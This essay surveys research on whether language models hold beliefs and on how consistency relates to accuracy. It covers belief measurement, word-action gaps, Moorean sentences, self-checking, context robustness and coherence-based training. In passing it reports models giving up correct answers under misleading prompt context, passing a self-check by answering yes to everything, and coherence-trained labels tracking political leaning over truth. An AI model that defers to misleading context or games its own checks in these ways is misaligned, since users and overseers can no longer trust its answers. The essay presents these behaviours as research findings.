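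Training a model to be truthful can turn its internal states into beliefs, because truth becomes part of the purpose of those states. Connecting a model to a camera or training it on text its developers chose for being true might do the same. Hofweber and colleagues admit that the people who rate a model's replies can reward only what they believe to be true, but human perception raises a similar problem, since it shows people only how things appear.

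Inconsistency is therefore no evidence against belief on their account, but it is hard to interpret because a chatbot has been through both kinds of training. Its conflicting answers may mean that it failed to be rational, or that it succeeded in learning from text that contradicts itself. To distinguish these, Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on text with a known amount of contradiction. In their early experiments, a model's probabilities followed the degree of incoherence in its training text. They take this to support the idea that rational standards have some effect on models, but a system that merely predicted text would do the same.

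Interpretationists start from behaviour instead. Smolin and Wilder quote a definition by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this definition, inconsistency counts against having beliefs, since the more a system's answers conflict, the worse any one set of beliefs will predict them. A system can still have beliefs if a few of its answers conflict, because the prediction only has to be good enough.

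*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a definition by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which a model believes a claim if it consistently affirms that claim, or something similar, when asked. Under this definition, a model that says yes half the time and no half the time has no belief either way, so it can't have contradictory ones. A model could still hold contradictory beliefs by consistently affirming both a claim and its negation.

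Smolin and Wilder turned interpretationism into a measurement. Let z be the degree of belief that they infer for a case. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient should have a kidney test, they assume that:

odds that the model says yes = A × [z ÷ (1 − z)]ᵇ

Here A and b are numbers that the method estimates for each kind of request, and b must be positive. Suppose A is 4 and b is 2. If z is 0.6, the odds are 4 × 1.5² = 9, so the model should answer yes 90% of the time. If z is 1/3, the odds are 4 × 0.5² = 1, so it should answer yes half the time.

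Requiring b to be positive makes z resemble a belief, because a stronger belief that the patient is ill can then never make the model less likely to order the test. Without such limits, a single number could encode any pattern of behaviour.

The other two domains were the party game Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Smolin and Wilder also tried inferring two numbers for each case instead of one. This should have helped if the models' replies came from several conflicting beliefs, but it brought no detectable improvement.

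They then trained the method on two of three domains and two of three ways of presenting a decision, and tested it on the remaining domain and presentation. Its predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones. For the best models, the reply to a single question asking for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other replies combined.

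The high failure rates that Filbry and colleagues found don't necessarily contradict this, because the two studies have different standards. Changing an answer from 50% to 55% breaks a rule of probability but barely affects a prediction about which patients the model will send for a test. Smolin and Wilder also included the same medical record in every request about a given patient, whereas Filbry and colleagues' questions about elections and wars included no evidence. The strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study were also newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

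Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models believe anything. Hofweber and colleagues could take that position on a model that only predicts text, however predictable its replies were.

### When words and actions conflict

Suppose a bet wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking if the event's probability is above 1/3, where the expected gain (2 × 1/3) equals the expected loss (1 × 2/3). For a bet that wins r points and loses one, the threshold is 1/(r + 1). If a model's answer gives an event a 60% chance but the model declines the two-point bet, the answer and the choice seem to reveal different beliefs.

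Smolin and Wilder presented the same choice in three ways: as a bet, as an instruction to act above a certain probability, and as a statement of how bad each kind of mistake would be. Weaker models often acted only at a higher degree of belief when the choice was presented as a bet. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

The weaker models' choices still tracked the inferred belief, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but convert them badly into decisions. If so, the model that refuses the bet may have a single belief and misapply it. It may also dislike risk, which is a preference and not a belief. Inferring a belief from an action requires an assumption about what the agent wants, and a mistaken assumption can make consistent beliefs appear to conflict.

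Smolin and Wilder cite a 2025 paper by Arka Pal and colleagues, which reports that the confidence models express doesn't match their actions. Geng and colleagues found a partial mismatch of this kind when beliefs changed. Besides asking models for their position, they gave them tasks in which the choice of a tool implied one, much as picking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. The share of cases that changed after a debate was as follows:

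| Model | Stated position changed | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |

Claude's behaviour changed more often than its stated position, while the other models' behaviour changed less often than their stated positions. In longer conversations with a persuader, stated positions shifted in the first few rounds and behaviour kept shifting after that. Fragmentation would produce this pattern if one fragment guided a model's statements and another guided its actions. But these results are totals over many cases, and to show a conflict, a tester would need to find particular cases in which a model's stated position conflicts with its action. Even then, a model might choose a vegan restaurant only because it predicts that the user would like it.

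### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining," although the sentence could easily be true, since it often rains without a given person believing it. The sentence passes both the syntactic and the semantic criterion for consistency because its two halves don't conflict in form and can both be true.

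The trouble comes from believing it. Let p be "it is raining":

1. Suppose someone believes "p, and I don't believe p".
2. Then they believe p.
3. So the second half, "I don't believe p", is false.

The belief "p, but I don't believe p" can't be true while anyone holds it. If the believer also notices that they believe p, their store of beliefs contains both "I believe p" and "I don't believe p", which formally contradict each other. A tester can catch such cases only by adding "I believe p" to the store for every p already in it.

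Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models recognise what is wrong with Moorean sentences, such as "p, but I don't believe that". They wrote a Moorean version, an ordinary version ("p, but that's okay") and a contradictory version ("p, but it isn't") of 200 statements, and asked the models whether the speaker made sense. Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least often, as people do.

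The oddness should disappear if Robin is not making a claim. In another version, a teacher has Robin read "the side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment, and Robin adds "but I don't believe that". This change raised the models' acceptance of the Moorean sentences by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and 40 when they didn't. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points respectively, so the models were responding to the difference between reading and asserting.

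Zheng and colleagues then asked the models what they themselves could say in various situations. The models would assert only what they believed, even when it went against their evidence. But when they inferred what Robin might believe from what she said, they allowed for speakers who broke this rule. Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences but did not apply it as a requirement on speakers.

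Some Moorean states may be reasonable. Zheng and colleagues describe a visitor to a glass walkway who has seen the inspection results and knows that people cross safely, yet steps back because the glass looks as if it will give way. She has good grounds for saying both "it is safe" and "I don't believe it is". Lewis might say that different fragments of her beliefs guide what she says about the walkway and what she does there.

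A chatbot can produce a Moorean pair even when no one is trying to elicit one. It might say that Paris is the capital of France, then answer a later question by saying that, as a computer program, it has no beliefs. If the chatbot is arational, both sentences are true, but the first doesn't express a belief. If it does believe that Paris is the capital, the second sentence is false, but a tester who compares only the contents of the two sentences will find no contradiction.

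## Is a more consistent model more reliable?

Every contradiction includes at least one wrong answer, so counting contradictions can put an upper limit on a model's accuracy, even without an answer key. If 100 answers contain ten contradictions, and no answer belongs to more than one of them, then at least ten answers are wrong and accuracy is at most 90%. But a model that never contradicts itself can still be inaccurate, because false answers can be consistent with each other.

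Suppose a model has to label a set of statements and their negations true or false. If it gives a statement and its negation opposite labels, either both labels are right or both are wrong. If it gives them the same label, exactly one is right. So if c is the share of pairs with opposite labels:

(1 − c) ÷ 2 ≤ accuracy ≤ (1 + c) ÷ 2

A model that is consistent on 60% of pairs has an accuracy between 20% and 80%. A perfectly consistent model could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%. Greater consistency therefore widens the range of possible accuracy in both directions. More consistent models may still tend to be more accurate in practice, as they were in Andrews and Sarkar's stock-market forecasts.

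### Easy ways to score well

Suppose a tester asks several models to label these statements true or false:

1. Ottawa is the capital of Canada.
2. Canada's capital is Ottawa.
3. Ottawa is not the capital of Canada.
4. Toronto is the capital of Canada.

| Model's behaviour | Paraphrase check (1 and 2) | Negation check (1 and 3) | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to answer | No conflict | No conflict | 0 of 4 |
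| Always answers "true" | No conflict | Conflict | 2 of 4 |
| Treats Toronto as the capital | No conflict | No conflict | 0 of 4 |
| Mislabels only statement 2 | Conflict | No conflict | 3 of 4 |

The model that is wrong about everything passes both checks, even though the most accurate model fails one. Reporting how many questions each model answered would expose the first model, and the negation check exposes the second. But the third model's answers are fully consistent with each other, so the tester needs to know something about Canada to find the mistake.

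Real models also repeat their mistakes. Tan, Sun and colleagues, in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if a model gives the same wrong answer every time it attempts a question. They found that larger models make far fewer errors that vary between attempts, but not far fewer self-consistent errors. Checking whether a model repeats its answer may therefore catch a smaller share of larger models' errors.

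### When a model checks its own work

Many automated systems have a language model check its own output, such as code it has written. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, applied a concept the same way when producing output and when checking it. A model first produced something with a required property, such as an example of Bayes' rule. The same model then judged, in a separate request, whether the result had that property.

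The study covered 491 concepts and 3,951 trials, using twelve kinds of test. Its score corrects for lucky agreement:

score = (agreement − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

On a yes-or-no test, where chance is 50%, agreement of 80% gives a score of (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Models averaged 0.89 when they had to produce a valid example of a concept and then judge it. They averaged −0.08, slightly worse than chance, when they had to justify a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning and then judge whether the reasoning was incomplete.

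The researchers then measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. More self-consistent models repeated more of them, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on medical exam questions. In their statistical model, going from chance-level to perfect self-consistency roughly triples the odds of repeating a mistake (e^1.116 ≈ 3.05).

This doesn't show that self-consistency causes mistakes. The link appeared only across models, and there were only ten, so some other difference between them could explain it. Within a single model, self-consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about that concept.

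The link also weakened substantially when the researchers excluded the test of incomplete reasoning. A model can pass that test by recognising the gap in its reasoning, which ought to help it avoid mistakes. But it could also pass by answering yes to everything, since "yes" is the consistent answer in all four tests of reasoning. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated self-consistency from a tendency to agree. Their result is a good reason not to choose a medical model for its self-consistency alone, but it is weak evidence that making a model less consistent would make it safer.

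### Repeating an answer and keeping it

A model that repeatedly gives the same correct answer may still abandon it when given misleading context. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on 995 questions that it had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Adding misleading context reduced its accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until other speakers in the prompt agreed on Jacob Palis.

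To predict which answers would survive, the researchers asked about related facts, which they call neighbours. Let p be the share of attempts in which the model answers the original question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ the shares for its m neighbours:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₘ)^(1/m)

If p is 1 and all four neighbours have 0.9, the score is 0.9. If the neighbours have 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is about 0.53, because one badly known neighbour lowers it sharply.

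Xu and colleagues tested the score on four models, using only questions that each model had always answered correctly. In some tests, other speakers gave a wrong answer, and in others they stated true facts about the wrong person, much like discussing Leibniz before a question about Newton. One piece of interference reduced Qwen3's accuracy to 82.4% on the 35% of questions with the highest scores, and to 70.8% on the 35% with the lowest. Asking the model to reconsider its answer made the drop smaller.

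It may be reasonable for a model to defer to several apparently informed people, but facts about Leibniz are no reason to change an answer about Newton. The neighbour score also lacks the main advantage of a consistency test, because the tester needs the correct answers to all the neighbouring questions. A model with a consistent but false account of Viana's career would score close to zero.

A test without an answer key can still use changes of context. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a sentence on the same topic, but with no bearing on the answer, before each question. For example, a question about a record that the singer Rosalía released in 2019 followed a remark that artists can release records in any year. They sampled 30 answers with and without such additions and measured how far the distribution of answers moved:

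cross-contextual consistency = 1 − distance between the two distributions

The distance runs from 0 to 1. One simple distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in each answer's share. If one answer's share falls from 90% to 60% and the only other answer's share rises from 10% to 40%, the distance is 0.3 and the consistency is 0.7.

The researchers compared this with repeating the same question and with asking the model how confident it was. The table shows how well each score separated correct answers from incorrect ones, as an AUROC averaged over 16 models:

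| Questions | Changed context | Repeated question | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.532 |
| Common sense | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.542 |
| Short factual questions | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.490 |
| School statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.496 |

Changing the context worked best on all six sets of questions in the study, though often by a small margin. Its worst results were on school statistics, where Wu and colleagues found a large cluster of questions that models answered wrongly but consistently. Under the definition, a model that guesses yes half the time in every context also has a consistency of 1, because its two distributions are identical.

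### Training a model on its own agreement

Consistency can also serve as a training signal, which is attractive when people can't reliably judge the answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. It starts with a model that has learned only to continue text, and searches for labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. For n examples with labels y₁ to yₙ, the score is:

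score = α × [log P(y₁ | the other labels) + ... + log P(yₙ | the other labels)] − number of logical conflicts

The model supplies the probabilities, and α sets how much they count. The search works as follows:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Choose another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the existing ones.
3. If this causes a logical conflict, compare the consistent ways of relabelling the pair and choose the one with the highest score.
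4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. Otherwise, keep it only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.
5. Repeat from step 2, revising earlier labels where necessary.

Suppose the examples are "lying is more harmless than honesty", "honesty is more harmless than lying", and a similar pair about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Logic requires only that the two statements in each pair get different labels. Calling honesty and correct code more harmless satisfies this rule, but so does calling lying and cheating more harmless. The method chooses between them using what the model has already learned about the word "harmless".

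Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the resulting labels. The table compares their accuracy with that of models trained on ordinary labels, and with contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method that looks for a consistent direction in a model's activations:

| Task | Model's own labels | Ordinary labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
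| Judging claims about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 68.0% | 65.5% (human judgements) | 53.0% |

They also used the method to help train a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the assistant performed as well as a version trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

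These results are impressive for a method without an answer key, but the accuracy comes from knowledge already in the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proves that favouring mutually predictable answers gives the highest guaranteed minimum accuracy within a family of similar methods, provided that the original model closely approximates how the correct answers arise. If it doesn't, the most predictable answers may be false.

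Wen and colleagues built a task to demonstrate such a failure. They imagined a user who likes only poems that mention the sun, but simply asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. Its labels matched the user's taste no better than chance. A model can label poems consistently by its own idea of quality and still be wrong about what this user wants. The model failed differently in the task of choosing between replies. When the researchers removed the penalty for logical conflicts, it almost always gave every example the same label.

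Labels can also follow a property that resembles truth, which is a more worrying failure. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods, including one that needs less computation and produces labels of similar accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Labels that sort statements by political side can be perfectly consistent and predict one another well, so the mistake may go unnoticed without an answer key.

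### Rewarding the majority answer

A simpler kind of training has a model attempt each question many times and rewards the attempts that match the most common answer. Suppose the model answers each of seven questions out of ten correctly in 60% of attempts. On each of the other three, it gives the right answer in 30% of attempts and a particular wrong answer more often. Accuracy starts at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 51%. If training makes the model give its most common answer every time, accuracy rises to 70%, but the model now gets the other three questions wrong in every attempt. Users also lose a possible warning sign, because the model's answers to those three questions no longer vary.

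*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives a model towards its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In experiments reported in *From the Inside Out* (2026), a Qwen model trained this way on competition mathematics gave increasingly consistent answers without a matching gain in accuracy.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that, at first, rewarding the majority answer helped only models specialised in mathematics. Another model improved on science questions, then collapsed after about 500 training steps as it converged on a single output. A Llama model that had initially failed benefited once the researchers trained it on worked examples of reasoning.

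### Should developers penalise contradictions?

The case for penalizing contradictions is strong when people or programs act on a model's answers. A user can't follow two incompatible instructions. When two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and a developer can detect this without knowing the correct answer. Irrelevant text also changes some models' answers too easily. When Xu and colleagues trained a model to give the same answers in different contexts, its accuracy on newly learned facts under misleading context was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the best alternative.

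Whether a penalty for contradictions improves accuracy depends on which answer the model changes. If it labels both a statement and its negation true, exactly one label is right. If training removes the conflict, the labels are either both right or both wrong. Let q be the probability that both are right. Average accuracy on such pairs then changes from 50% to q, so the penalty raises accuracy on them only if q is above 50%. Kassner and colleagues' repair program, for instance, fixed many answers but also made some correct ones wrong.

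Penalizing inconsistency can also encourage a model to say less, or to repeat one mistake everywhere. Xu and colleagues warn that training a model to ignore context could make its false beliefs harder to correct. Some inconsistency is also reasonable. In the paradox of the preface, an author has good reason to believe each claim in a book, and also to believe that the book contains at least one error.

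Penalising contradictions makes most sense when developers can also check accuracy on some of the questions and count how many the model declines to answer. Without an independent check, it is safer to send conflicting answers to a person, who can look up which one is wrong, than to train the model until the conflict disappears. Developers should also keep some consistency tests out of training, since a model trained to pass one test may still contradict itself elsewhere.
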